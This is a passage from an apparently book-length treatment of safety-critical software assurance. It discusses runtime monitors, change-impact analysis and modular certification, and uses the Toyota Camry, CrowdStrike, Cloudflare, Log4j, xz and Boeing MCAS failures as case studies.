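The most public dispute over whether a protection was independent concerned the Toyota Camry. In September 2007 a 2005 Camry accelerated out of control in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the 2013 trial, *Bookout v. Toyota*, Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that the throttle software was defective.

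In Barr's account, one task (a program that the operating system schedules) calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the safety checks that should have caught a throttle fault. The task and its checks shared the main processor and its memory. He testified that a single flipped bit in the operating system's records could stop the task while the rest of the software kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and the same event would have disabled the checks. A watchdog timer should have reset the processor, but other software kept restarting the timer, so it did not detect that the task had stopped.

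The car also had a second chip that monitored the main processor. Barr testified that one of its checks could detect the dead task, but only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped might have had to take a foot off the brake before the check could detect the failure.

NASA had reached a different conclusion in 2011, after studying Toyota's throttle system for the US road-safety regulator. Its engineers found no electronic fault that could explain the reported cases of sudden acceleration. The regulator blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies agreed that the regulator had been justified in closing its investigation. Toyota argued at the trial that Bookout had made a pedal error.

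NASA had also warned that its failure to find a cause did not prove that the electronics were sound. Barr said NASA had wrongly believed that the main memory had hardware to correct flipped bits. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. But nobody recovered direct evidence that a task had stopped in Bookout's car.

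The two sides disagreed mainly about what had caused real crashes, but Barr's criticism of the design doesn't depend on what caused them. If one event can stop both the throttle task and its checks, those checks cannot justify reviewing the task less strictly, however many other faults they would catch.

### False alarms

A monitor can also switch to the fallback when nothing is wrong. If it does so once in 1,000 hours, and the component fails dangerously once in 10,000, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. If switching causes harm one time in 1,000, perhaps because the fallback is less capable, the false alarms add 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour. That equals the rate of dangerous failures that the independent 99 per cent monitor misses.

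In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Taiwan's accident investigators found that the monitoring in each computer had wrongly detected a fault in the rudder commands and shut the computer down. Aircraft using this software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without a known case of this problem.

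Moving the trigger threshold further from the danger gives the fallback more time but usually causes more false alarms. The system may also switch back and forth if the aircraft stays near the threshold, which Nagarajan and colleagues advise designers to prevent. Under the 2017 edition of F3269, manufacturers were to minimise false alarms because they undermine users' confidence. According to ASTM, that edition also treated repeated use of the fallback during one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was performing badly. Owners who have reviewed that function lightly should therefore investigate frequent switches, even if every flight ended safely.

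### Hazards the monitor cannot observe

Collins Aerospace's 2020 presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* claims that a learned component can still contain surprises without affecting the system's safety. This is true only if the monitor can detect every dangerous surprise. A monitor that measures an infusion pump's motor can detect that the motor is running too fast, but not that the nurse has loaded the wrong drug. If the monitor and the dose control read the same faulty sensor, both may register a wrong rate as correct.

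Physical damage can also invalidate the monitor's limits. Designers calculate them for an aircraft in a certain condition, and a damaged wing may make the safe margin much smaller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) therefore extended Simplex with a more robust fallback and a second monitor, which estimates how uncertain the system's behaviour has become. The system can then switch to the fallback because of that uncertainty, even if the aircraft is still inside its normal limits.

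A monitor also checks only the requirements its designers thought of. If a new version of the pump's display sends patients' names to the wrong server, a dose monitor won't detect the error, because every dose is correct. AI monitors can cover more, but it is harder to establish what they miss.

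## After a change, what has to be verified again?

Partitioning and monitors limit the harm a changed component can do, but engineers must still work out which earlier tests, reviews and proofs the change may have invalidated. This is called change-impact analysis. If every component has a contract, they usually need to re-verify only the changed component and any component that relied on a guarantee the changed one no longer gives. A change to something all the components share, such as the schedule or the kernel, can affect them all.

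### The procedure

The analysis has six steps:

1. Identify everything that differs from the last verified version.
2. Find the contracts that the change touches, including limits on memory and processor time.
3. Follow the dependencies. If a component can no longer meet a guarantee, check each component that relies on it, then check whether those components can still meet their own guarantees.
4. List the claims that have lost their support.
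5. Renew the evidence for those claims, or alter the change so that the old evidence applies again.
6. Have someone who didn't make the change check the analysis, especially the reasons for leaving components out.

For the first step, FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists code as well as development tools, processors and configuration data, particularly data that switch functions on or off. If programmers rebuild a pump's software with a new compiler, the machine code of every component may change even though nobody has edited the source code. Earlier tests would then no longer cover the code running in the pump.

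FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) lists ten analyses for assessing a software change. One traces the change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests. Others examine the remaining memory and processor time, the flow of data and control between components, input and output, and the mechanisms that enforce partitioning. A change to larger digits on a pump's display might pass the tracing analysis, because no requirement for dose control mentions digits, but the timing analysis would show that the display takes longer to draw them.

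Engineers can record the result by labelling each component. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide to a standard for developing aircraft systems, lists four labels: new, modified, affected, and "unmodified and unaffected". If engineers reviewed only edited code, they would miss the affected components.

### Why ordinary interfaces are not enough

An analysis that follows only declared interfaces can miss what happens when a component breaks. When Rushby wrote *Modular Certification* (2001), regulators certified each aircraft as a whole. He asked whether a supplier could instead have a component certified largely on its own and then reuse that work on several aircraft.

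His counterexample is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, a tyre carries the aircraft's weight along the runway and gives off heat after the wheels retract. Engineers can specify its strength, its durability and how well it clears water. But a disintegrating tyre can also puncture the fuel tanks in the wings, as became clear when a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000. That route from tyre to tank is not part of any normal interface. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, and engineers can find out only by examining the tyre and that aircraft together.

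Rushby concludes that separate certification is infeasible in its most general form. Certifying control software apart from the equipment it controls is also unworkable. He therefore proposes a narrower approach, in which engineers would certify each program for a particular aircraft but would use assumptions about the other programs on the shared computer instead of examining them all together. Someone certifying the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, could assume that the engine controller meets its contract.

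Rely-guarantee reasoning already provides a contract between components that work. Certification must also show that a component does nothing dangerous when others fail, so the contract has to include guarantees about failed states. For example, a thrust reverser may normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but it should check that the data are intact and recent, and respond safely if they are not. It may also have to assume that the engine controller never loses control of the engine, which the engine controller's own certification has to establish anyway.

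Partitioning ensures that a failed program can affect others only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly. Rushby argues that a failed component can still meet some guarantees, because it can have several parts that fail independently. For example, if the engine-control software fails, a mechanical backup might control the engine or shut it down safely.

Engineers must then verify three properties of each component, under all the faults they have agreed to consider:

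- Safe function: it performs its own task safely.
- True guarantees: it delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- Controlled failure: its failure doesn't cause a worse failure in another component.

Rushby defines controlled failure using numbered levels of guarantee. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher numbers mean weaker guarantees. A component must deliver level *i* or better if its internal faults are no worse than level *i* and every component it interacts with delivers level *i* or better. The next table applies this rule to an invented pump.

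| Level | Flow sensor program | Dose control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reading at most 50 ms old | The set rate, within 2 per cent |
| 1 | No reading, with a warning that it is missing | The set rate, within 4 per cent, estimated from the motor's turns |
| 2 | No guarantee | A stopped motor and an alarm |

If the sensor program falls to level 1, dose control may also fall to level 1, but it must keep pumping. Suppose the sensor program also checks itself against the rate that dose control reports, and shuts down when that report becomes less accurate. A brief loss of one sensor reading then lowers dose control to level 1, the less accurate report lowers the sensor program to level 2, and dose control stops the motor, which ends the infusion. This design breaks the rule because the sensor program shut down when it had only a level 1 fault and dose control was still delivering level 1.

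Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. If the receiver must acknowledge each message, the sender can wait forever when the receiver fails, so the failure spreads to the sender. He prefers protocols in which the sender never waits and the receiver handles missing or old data.

The proposal risks circular reasoning. The claims that dose control works if the display works, and that the display works if dose control works, can both be true even when neither component works. A sound argument has to proceed step by step in time, showing that each component keeps its guarantee at the next moment if the other has kept its own so far. Rushby cites a rule that avoids the circularity. He had checked the rule with a proof program but had not yet extended it to several levels of failure. He expects the method to be practical only where components do not depend on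 one another in strong or complex ways.

### Dividing the safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposes dividing the safety case into modules along the same lines as the system. Each module lists the claims it supports, the evidence and operating conditions it uses, and the claims it needs from other modules. When one module supports another, the engineers record the agreement as a contract.

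Without contracts between the modules of a safety case, its owners may have to reassess the whole case after a change, even if most of it turns out to be unaffected, because they can't justify leaving any part unexamined. With contracts, they can stop the analysis at a module whose contract still holds. Kelly wants contracts to name results instead of methods. If an application's argument relies on "memory is partitioned" rather than on a particular chip, the owners can replace the memory hardware and supply a new argument for that claim without changing the application's argument.

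Two modules can each be sound but incompatible. For example, one might assume an operating temperature of 10 to 20 °C and the other 20 to 30 °C. A more troublesome conflict is when the calculations in one module assume that two parts of the system are independent, while a diagram in another shows that they are connected.

Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, classify changes by how many modules of the safety case they affect. The safety case they use has one module each for application A, application B, the interactions between the two, and the whole system.

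- In a local change, a programmer rewrites A but keeps its contracts. Only A's module needs revision.
- In a non-local change, A starts to interact with B differently. The engineers revise A's module and the interaction module, but can leave B's alone if the interaction module still supports the same promises to B.
- In an architectural change, new memory management allows the applications to affect each other in ways that were previously impossible. All four modules may need revision.

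These are illustrations rather than project measurements, so they don't establish how often real changes are local. Bate and Kelly also warn that safety is a property of the whole system. Separate arguments for A and B cannot show that the two are safe together, so the interactions have their own module.

### Six applications on one kernel

*Partitioning* (Charrier, 2015) gives easier updates as one of two common reasons for partitioning software in safety systems. To see how much re-verification partitioning can save, suppose a pump runs six applications on a separation kernel, with the following contracts.

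| Application | Guarantee | Clients that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor program | A reading at most 50 ms old | Dose control, alarm |
| Dose control | The set rate, within 2 per cent, and a report of it | Display, log |
| Display | Only rates that the nurse has confirmed | Dose control |
| Alarm | A sound within 1 second of a blockage, and a record of it | Log |
| Log | A complete record of the treatment | Upload program |
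| Upload program | A copy of the record for the hospital | None |

When a programmer makes an internal change to the alarm, such as giving it a better way to recognise a blockage, the engineers verify that it still sounds within a second, sends its record, and fits within its allotted memory and processor time. If it does, they don't have to re-verify the other five applications.

A new filter makes the sensor readings smoother but weakens the sensor program's guarantee, because readings can now be 200 ms old. The engineers re-verify the sensor program and examine its two clients, the alarm and dose control. The alarm needs at most 700 ms after it receives a reading, so its total delay rises from 750 to 900 ms. The alarm still meets its own guarantee, so this branch of the analysis stops. Dose control can now hold the rate only within 4 per cent.

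If the engineers improve dose control until it meets the old limit of 2 per cent, they have three applications to re-verify. If they accept 4 per cent instead, they must also re-verify the display and the log, which makes five. The upload program is unaffected because it needs only a complete record. The engineers must also check the pump against its overall accuracy requirement, because a dose that satisfies every revised contract might still be too inaccurate for the patient.

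**A new time schedule.** The integrator lengthens the kernel's repeating schedule from 50 to 60 ms. Although no application's code has changed, the engineers must check that each of the six still gets enough time, soon enough. Their evidence about calculations, such as the conversion of a typed number into a rate, remains valid. But the sensor program runs once per cycle, so its readings can now be 60 ms old, which is older than it guarantees. The engineers therefore have to examine dose control and the alarm, as they did for the new filter.

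If a new kernel keeps every guarantee of the old one, including its maximum delays, the engineers renew the kernel's own evidence and can keep the applications' evidence. Renewing the kernel's evidence may still take a lot of work, as it did when seL4 added reply capabilities. If the new kernel instead adds an area of memory that every application can write to, any of the six applications could affect any of the other five. That makes 6 × 5 = 30 one-way routes, compared with seven in the table. The engineers need a new argument for all 30, because even two applications with a contract could now bypass it.

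| Change | What the engineers re-verify | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change to the alarm | The alarm | Local |
| Older sensor readings | Three applications, or five if dose control's guarantee also weakens | Non-local |
| New schedule | The timing of all six, and any guarantee that the new timing breaks | Architectural |
| Kernel with the same guarantees | The kernel | Local |
| Kernel with new shared memory | The kernel, all six applications and all 30 routes | Architectural |

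Under uniform review, the engineers would re-verify all six applications after every change. Verifying only the smaller sets is sufficient only if the contracts are complete, so the engineers should also test the assembled pump after each change, which might reveal a dependency that the table omits.

### How regulators sort changes

Regulators classify changes mainly to decide how closely to supervise them. Under the FAA's 2003 order, a developer could make a minor change to approved software without further supervision, but still had to document and verify it. Major changes needed more FAA involvement.

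The order's examples of changes that could affect safety include those to software levels, partitioning, safety monitors and the information pilots use for flight decisions. It also gives some numerical warning signs:

- less than 5 per cent of memory remains spare
- less than 10 per cent of processor time remains spare
- less than 5 per cent of input or output capacity remains spare
- developers must repeat more than half of the coverage analysis for data and control passing between components.

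The order required different amounts of work for different components on the affected list. When developers brought older software up to DO-178B, they might not have to measure again how thoroughly tests exercised the code inside a component that was affected but not edited, but they still had to test its connections with other components and the functions that the change affected.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted the chapter containing these categories and numbers, along with 11 other chapters. The FAA had moved some of their topics to newer circulars and dropped the rest. Its 2017 circular on DO-178C, which the FAA lists as active, requires a developer who follows it to analyse the impact of changing previously approved software and then do whatever verification the analysis shows is needed. The circular's companion document on best practices has no numerical margins,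 so developers today can use the old numbers only as rules of thumb.

AIA (2022), a report by the Aerospace Industries Association, divides changes to a whole aircraft more finely, into minor, major but not significant, major and significant, and major and substantial. It recommends first separating the parts engineers propose to change from those the change may affect. It also found that the aviation guidance for security changes did not fit the established procedures for systems, software and hardware. A team could therefore need two analyses of the same update.

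The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has a comparable scheme called assurance continuity. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), which covers smart cards, the scheme is meant to avoid repeating earlier evaluation work when a change doesn't require it. Developers describe a change and its effects in an impact analysis report. A minor change can go through maintenance, which extends the existing certification to the new version, while a major change needs re-evaluation.

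*Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), also provides for re-assessment, in which evaluators check whether an unchanged product still resists current attacks. Security evidence can go out of date even if the owners change nothing, because attackers learn new methods.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, has a category for routine changes. Its *Significant Changes* lets regular maintenance that affects security run without a person involved, if the provider has mature procedures for finding and correcting problems. Replacing every physical firewall to fix a vulnerability would not qualify, because nobody does that routinely. The rule makes frequent security fixes practical, but a routine procedure can still install a harmful change. A routine procedure would be a poor reason to let a pump's updater replace dose control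 without analysing that particular version.

### Choosing which tests to run again

Renewing evidence usually includes regression testing, and a large system may have thousands of old tests. The FAA's 2003 order requires the analysis to identify which tests to repeat, but gives no method for selecting them. Software researchers have studied this problem as regression test selection.

In the 1990s, Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold defined a selection of existing tests as safe if it includes every test that would produce a different result on the changed program. A safe selection finds every new fault that the whole existing test suite would have found. It can't find a fault that none of those tests reveals, so "safe" in this sense doesn't mean that the product can't hurt anyone.

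A common method is to use a tool that records which files each test uses and, after a change, repeats only the tests that use an edited file. If a pump has 1,000 tests and 60 of them use the edited file, the tool repeats those 60 and skips the other 940. This is safe only if everything else that could alter a skipped test's result also stays the same. On a processor without time partitioning, slower display code might make a dose-control test fail even though that test uses none of the display's files.

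Gligoric, Eloussi and Marinov (2015) tested Ekstazi, a file-based tool for selecting regression tests, in *Practical Regression Test Selection with Dynamic File Dependencies*. Across 615 versions of 32 open-source projects, it reduced total testing time, including the time the tool needed, by 32 per cent on average. For projects with longer test suites, the saving was 54 per cent. Projects with quick tests gain less because recording and analysing dependencies also takes time.

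Facebook has used a less cautious method. In *Predictive Test Selection* (2019), Machalica and colleagues trained a model on past test results to select the tests that a change was likely to break. In production, this halved the computing needed to test changes while still detecting more than 95 per cent of individual test failures and more than 99.9 per cent of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and any one of them is enough to reveal it.

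At a rate of 99.9 per cent, ten of every 10,000 faulty changes would escape this stage of testing. A company that can quickly withdraw a faulty web feature might accept that, but it would be harder to accept in dose control, where the first sign of an escaped fault might be an overdose. Neither study tested safety-critical software. Both measured success against existing tests, so they cannot show how many harmful faults the full test suites would also have missed.

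### Where the analysis fails

Change-impact analysis follows recorded dependencies, so it misses any that nobody recorded, and a battery shared with a phone app is easy to leave out of the record. It can also miss a dependency whose record is hard to find. For example, an analyst who started from Ariane 5's new trajectory had no easy way to trace it to the unprotected conversion in the guidance software.

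Tracing tools can miss components that a change affects. Eclipse S-CORE's *Impact Analysis Template*, a form from an open-source project for vehicle software, has developers use the links between requirements, design and code to find everything a change affects. If an earlier programmer omitted a link, the completed form can look thorough and still leave out the component that fails. A reviewer who checks only the listed components would miss it too. It is more useful to ask what else shares memory, a processor, files, accounts or a power supply with the changed component.

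Many small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose dose control has a 20 ms slot and needs 12 ms. The team compares each new version only with the one before and treats any change that adds less than 1 ms as minor. After nine changes of 0.9 ms each, dose control needs 20.1 ms and overruns its slot, although every change was minor. The FAA's old warning sign would have appeared after the seventh change, when dose control needed 18.3 ms and less than 10 per cent of the slot was spare, because the sign depends on the time remaining and not on the size of the latest change.

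Other combinations of changes have no running total to watch. The two changes that left the pump's display as the only protection against typing errors would each have looked harmless if analyzed separately. The Eclipse S-CORE form has a place to list dependencies on other change requests, which helps if both requests are open at once, but these two were months apart. To notice the problem, the second analyst would have had to compare the new version with the last fully verified one, in which dose control did not depend on the display to catch typing errors.

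## What happens when a privileged component is taken for an ordinary one?

When engineers mistake a privileged component for an ordinary one, they release changes to it under checks meant for less dangerous components, and a fault in it can then stop or expose the whole system. This happened in five well-documented cases between 2018 and 2025. Uniform review would probably have prevented or contained the failures at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. As most projects practise it, uniform review would probably have missed the faults in Log4j and xz. It would have helped with Boeing's MCAS only if it had included a new safety assessment.

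### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs a "sensor" on each customer's computer to look for signs of attack. Part of the sensor is a driver inside the Windows kernel, so a serious fault in the driver crashes the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updating the company's sensor. New sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. For "Rapid Response Content", the patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for, a program called the Content Validator checked each new file, and CrowdStrike then released it without a staged rollout. The company classed these files as configuration data and stressed that they were neither code nor a kernel driver.

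CrowdStrike's kernel driver read the company's content files and acted on them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a new version of one content file and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Windows computers that had received it crashed, and many kept restarting and crashing. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, and notes disruption at hospitals and airlines.

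CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input fields defined for this type of content and the 20 values the sensor's code supplied. Earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the driver never had to fetch the missing value. One pattern in the July file needed a real comparison in that field, so the driver read past the end of its list, found an invalid address and crashed Windows.

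The Content Validator passed the file because it was also written for 21 values. But the miscount was in the sensor's code, which had passed the strict route in February. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike also puts each sensor release through Microsoft's certification tests for drivers, but those tests use the content files that exist at the time of testing, so they could not cover a file written months later.

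Uniform review would therefore have missed the miscount in February, but it would almost certainly have caught the July file. If CrowdStrike had sent that file through the same stages as code, its own computers would have crashed first. Even a simple test would have exposed the fault, because the driver failed at the next relevant notification from Windows.

CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new set of patterns, releasing it in stages, and letting customers decide when to accept it. It also made the driver check the length of its list before reading from it. That check suits separate review better than the other changes because it prevents this kind of bad file from crashing the machine.

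### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. Its proxies, the programs that requests pass through, include a module that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The module's machine-learning model needs a "feature file" listing the traits it uses. In November 2025, an automatic process generated this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to the entire network.

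Cloudflare (2025) explains how the file stopped the proxies on 18 November. Engineers had changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file did not specify which set of tables to use, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the proxy stopped because its code did not handle the resulting error. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages until engineers restored an older file about three hours later.

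The engineers had been changing the database gradually, which would normally limit the damage, but a query that ran on any updated part of the database could produce a bad file for the whole network. Because the update was gradual, good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again, which led the investigators to wrongly suspect an attack at first.

The file did not go through the checks that Cloudflare applied to software. According to Cloudflare (2026), a new software version went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers and then to a growing share of everyone else, and the system could reverse it automatically if something went wrong. Configuration skipped these stages and reached the network within seconds. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out another configuration change while protecting customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. That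 change cut off 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

Uniform review would have put configuration through the same stages as code. Cloudflare believes this would have revealed the November fault while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. But people could not have reviewed every version of a file that changes every five minutes, so the checks had to be automatic.

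In May 2026 the company announced that it had finished the changes that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses harmful changes. If a proxy can't read a new feature file, it now keeps the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one. Programmers may now use `unwrap`, the Rust function that had turned the error into a crash, only in tests and build scripts. AI reviewers flag code that breaks such rules so that a person can look at it.

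Where Cloudflare has divided a service by type of customer, it still updates the least critical parts quickly and often, and the most critical parts more slowly.

Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026 despite stricter review (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The company had written a program to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. The program's request for the list of those blocks left one value blank, so the server returned every customer's blocks, and the program began deleting them all. It had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

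The code had passed review and testing, but both had focused on the steps a customer would follow, and no test covered the program making changes without a customer's request. The code was also part of the same effort to make Cloudflare's changes safer.

### Log4j's lookup feature

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and thousands of other software packages include it. Many users of those packages did not know it was there, and those who did had little reason to think it did more than write lines to a log.

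In July 2013 a contributor proposed letting Log4j look up values through JNDI, a Java service that finds data and objects, including ones on other computers. With this feature, if a log message contained a specially marked expression, Log4j could contact the server named in it, and that server could supply code for the program to run. Programs often log text typed by strangers, such as a user name on a login page, so an attacker who typed the right expression could take control of the program that logged it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) records that US government analysts gave this vulnerability, known as Log4Shell, the highest possible severity score.

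Log4j's team reviewed and accepted the new feature through their standard process, a day after the contributor filed the request. An engineer at Alibaba first reported the flaw to Apache in November 2021. Apache's developers told the board that automated security testing would not have caught it, although an extensive audit of the code might have. The board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications could have found it, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for one.

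Uniform review at the project's ordinary level missed the flaw. A specialist's review of every change might have caught it, but a team without the resources for one such review could hardly have done hundreds. This case favours separate review, provided that somebody had noticed what the new feature did. Before July 2013, a bad log message might at worst have filled a disk or misled an investigator, but afterwards it could run a stranger's code with all the permissions of the program that wrote the log.

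The repair was slow because few owners knew where they used Log4j. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that kept software bills of materials (lists of a product's components), but none reported using them to find Log4j. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and attackers had generally used it less than many experts predicted. The board still expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

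### The xz backdoor

The xz package compresses files on Linux systems, and other programs can use its library, liblzma. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that logins to some of his Debian machines were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a rejected login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to code that somebody had hidden in two recent versions of the library.

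OpenSSH, the server that handles these logins, does not itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to notify systemd, the program that manages a computer's services. The modified server loads a systemd library, which in turn loads liblzma. A compression library was therefore running inside the process that decides who may log in. From there, the hidden code replaced a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a user's key. Freund had not worked out exactly what an attacker could do with it, but thought it probably allowed some form of access without a valid login.

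The attacker had put most of the hidden code in two files in xz's public repository that looked like test data, one of them supposedly a damaged archive. A reviewer who opened them would have seen only compressed data. In the first affected version, no test used either file. The line that activated them appeared only in the release archives from which distributions build their packages, not in the repository. It took effect only in certain builds of those packages, and the hidden code stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

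Reviewers normally read changes to the source code in the repository. Reviewing every component this way would have missed the backdoor, however careful the reviewers were. Reviewers who also checked data files might have asked why the project had test files that no test used. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have shown the extra line. Someone other than the person who added the files would have had to make these checks, because Freund thought that person was either involved or had suffered a severe break-in. Even requiring two people to review all code would have helped only if they examined what the distributions built.

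Reviewing privileged components separately would have been no better than reviewing every component alike if reviewers had classified liblzma by its purpose, compression. If they had instead listed everything that OpenSSH loaded, they could have asked why a login server needed a compression library. A program can send systemd a short notification message without liblzma, so they could have removed the library from the process instead of reviewing it.

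Freund discovered the backdoor early, when few distributions had adopted the affected versions, and mostly in pre-release editions. But he found it because it was slow, and reviewers cannot rely on a backdoor being slow.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to do this repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports 346 deaths.

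Boeing rated an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem. According to press reports in 2019, Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA assumed MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it, so the limit on each command did not limit the total movement. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

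The FAA did not scrutinize MCAS's larger authority. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) was written by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in overseeing it, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found that Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures", that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately, and that the certification documents did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

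A uniform review of the software against its requirements would probably have passed MCAS, because the requirements allowed one faulty sensor to trigger repeated commands. To catch the problem, reviewers would have had to repeat the safety assessment with the new limit, then expose pilots in a simulator to the false readings and alarms that such a fault would cause. Separate review requires the same assessment, because an engineer cannot know how strictly to review a function without knowing how much harm it can do.

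### Which cases support uniform review

| Case | What the review would have needed | Would uniform review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | A trial of the content file on a few real computers | Almost certainly |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Automatic checks and a gradual release for configuration | Probably, after it had affected some traffic |
| Log4j | A focused review by someone who understood JNDI's risks | Not at the project's ordinary level |
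| xz | A check of the test data and release archives | Not if reviewers read only source code |
| MCAS | A new safety assessment after the authority increased | Only if it included that assessment |

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare already had a strict process for code but exempted data from it. Ending the exemption was feasible, and Cloudflare did it in just over six months. The two cases are good evidence against reviewing a component less strictly just because it is a data file. They are weaker evidence for reviewing every component alike, because both companies could also have protected themselves by classifying these files as privileged.

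The review of Log4j lacked expertise and the review of xz lacked access to the right files, and more of the same review would not have supplied either. MCAS needed a better judgement of the hazard.

These five cases don't show how often engineers misjudge a component. They became famous because they went badly, and nobody has published a count of the lightly reviewed changes that did no harm. The conclusions about CrowdStrike and Cloudflare also rely on the companies' own accounts of their failures.

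The staged rollouts those two companies chose as a remedy have a further limit in safety-critical systems, because they expose a fault by letting it affect a few users first. That might mean a brief outage for some of Cloudflare's free customers, but the first users of an infusion pump would be patients, so the early stages of its rollout would have to take place on test equipment.

### A test for privilege

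People described the five components by their form or purpose, as configuration, logging, compression or help for the pilots. None of these descriptions revealed how much harm a fault could do. It is safer to ignore the component's purpose and suppose that it does the worst thing its position allows. For each safety or security requirement, an engineer can ask six questions:

- What can it read? Access to passwords or patient records is enough to break a requirement to keep them secret. If the component also interprets text from outsiders, as Log4j did, they may be able to control it.
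- What can it write? This includes changes it makes through other systems, such as moving a stabiliser or deleting a customer's addresses.
- What can it spend? Memory, processor time and battery charge all count. Tandem's phone app stopped insulin pumps by draining their batteries.
- What can it block? A component that only supplies data can still stop another that waits for the data or crashes on reading it.
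- Whose process does it run in? A library normally has all the access of the program that loads it, whether or not it needs any.
- Who acts on its output? If a program or a person will act on it without an independent check, the component has some of their authority.

A component is privileged if any answer means that it could break the requirement by itself. A bad CrowdStrike content file could stop the computer because a kernel driver acted on it. Judged by the first two questions alone, the file would have seemed harmless, since it could not read, write or run anything. Cloudflare's feature file is similar. For liblzma, asking whose process it ran in would have been enough to show that it was privileged.

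The infusion pump's drug library is also only a data file. But if dose control relies on the library's limits to reject a dangerous rate, a wrong limit could let an overdose through, so the library is privileged for that requirement. The application that charts exported logs would be privileged too if staff used its charts to set a dose.

The test will mark many components as privileged. Every library that OpenSSH loads could let in an attacker, so none qualifies for a lighter review. The same is true of the libraries in most large programs that run as a single process. Owners who want a lighter review for some of those components must first isolate them and then repeat the test.

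The answers also depend on who applies the test. OpenSSH's developers had not put liblzma in their program, and someone reading only xz's source code could not have known that a login server would load it. The connection existed only in the systems that the distributions assembled. Whoever assembles the final system should therefore apply the test and list what each running process loads, as well as what the design documents show.

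### When to repeat the test

Engineers should repeat the test whenever a change could alter one of the answers. The cases suggest four occasions:

- The component gains a new ability or more authority, as Log4j did in 2013 and MCAS did after its flight tests.
- Another component starts to load it or rely on its output. The distributions' change to OpenSSH made liblzma privileged for logins although xz itself had not changed.
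- Somebody changes its permissions, its accounts or the source of its input. Cloudflare's change to the database altered a file that the engineers had not touched.
- Somebody removes or weakens a safeguard elsewhere, as when a programmer deleted dose control's check against the drug library.

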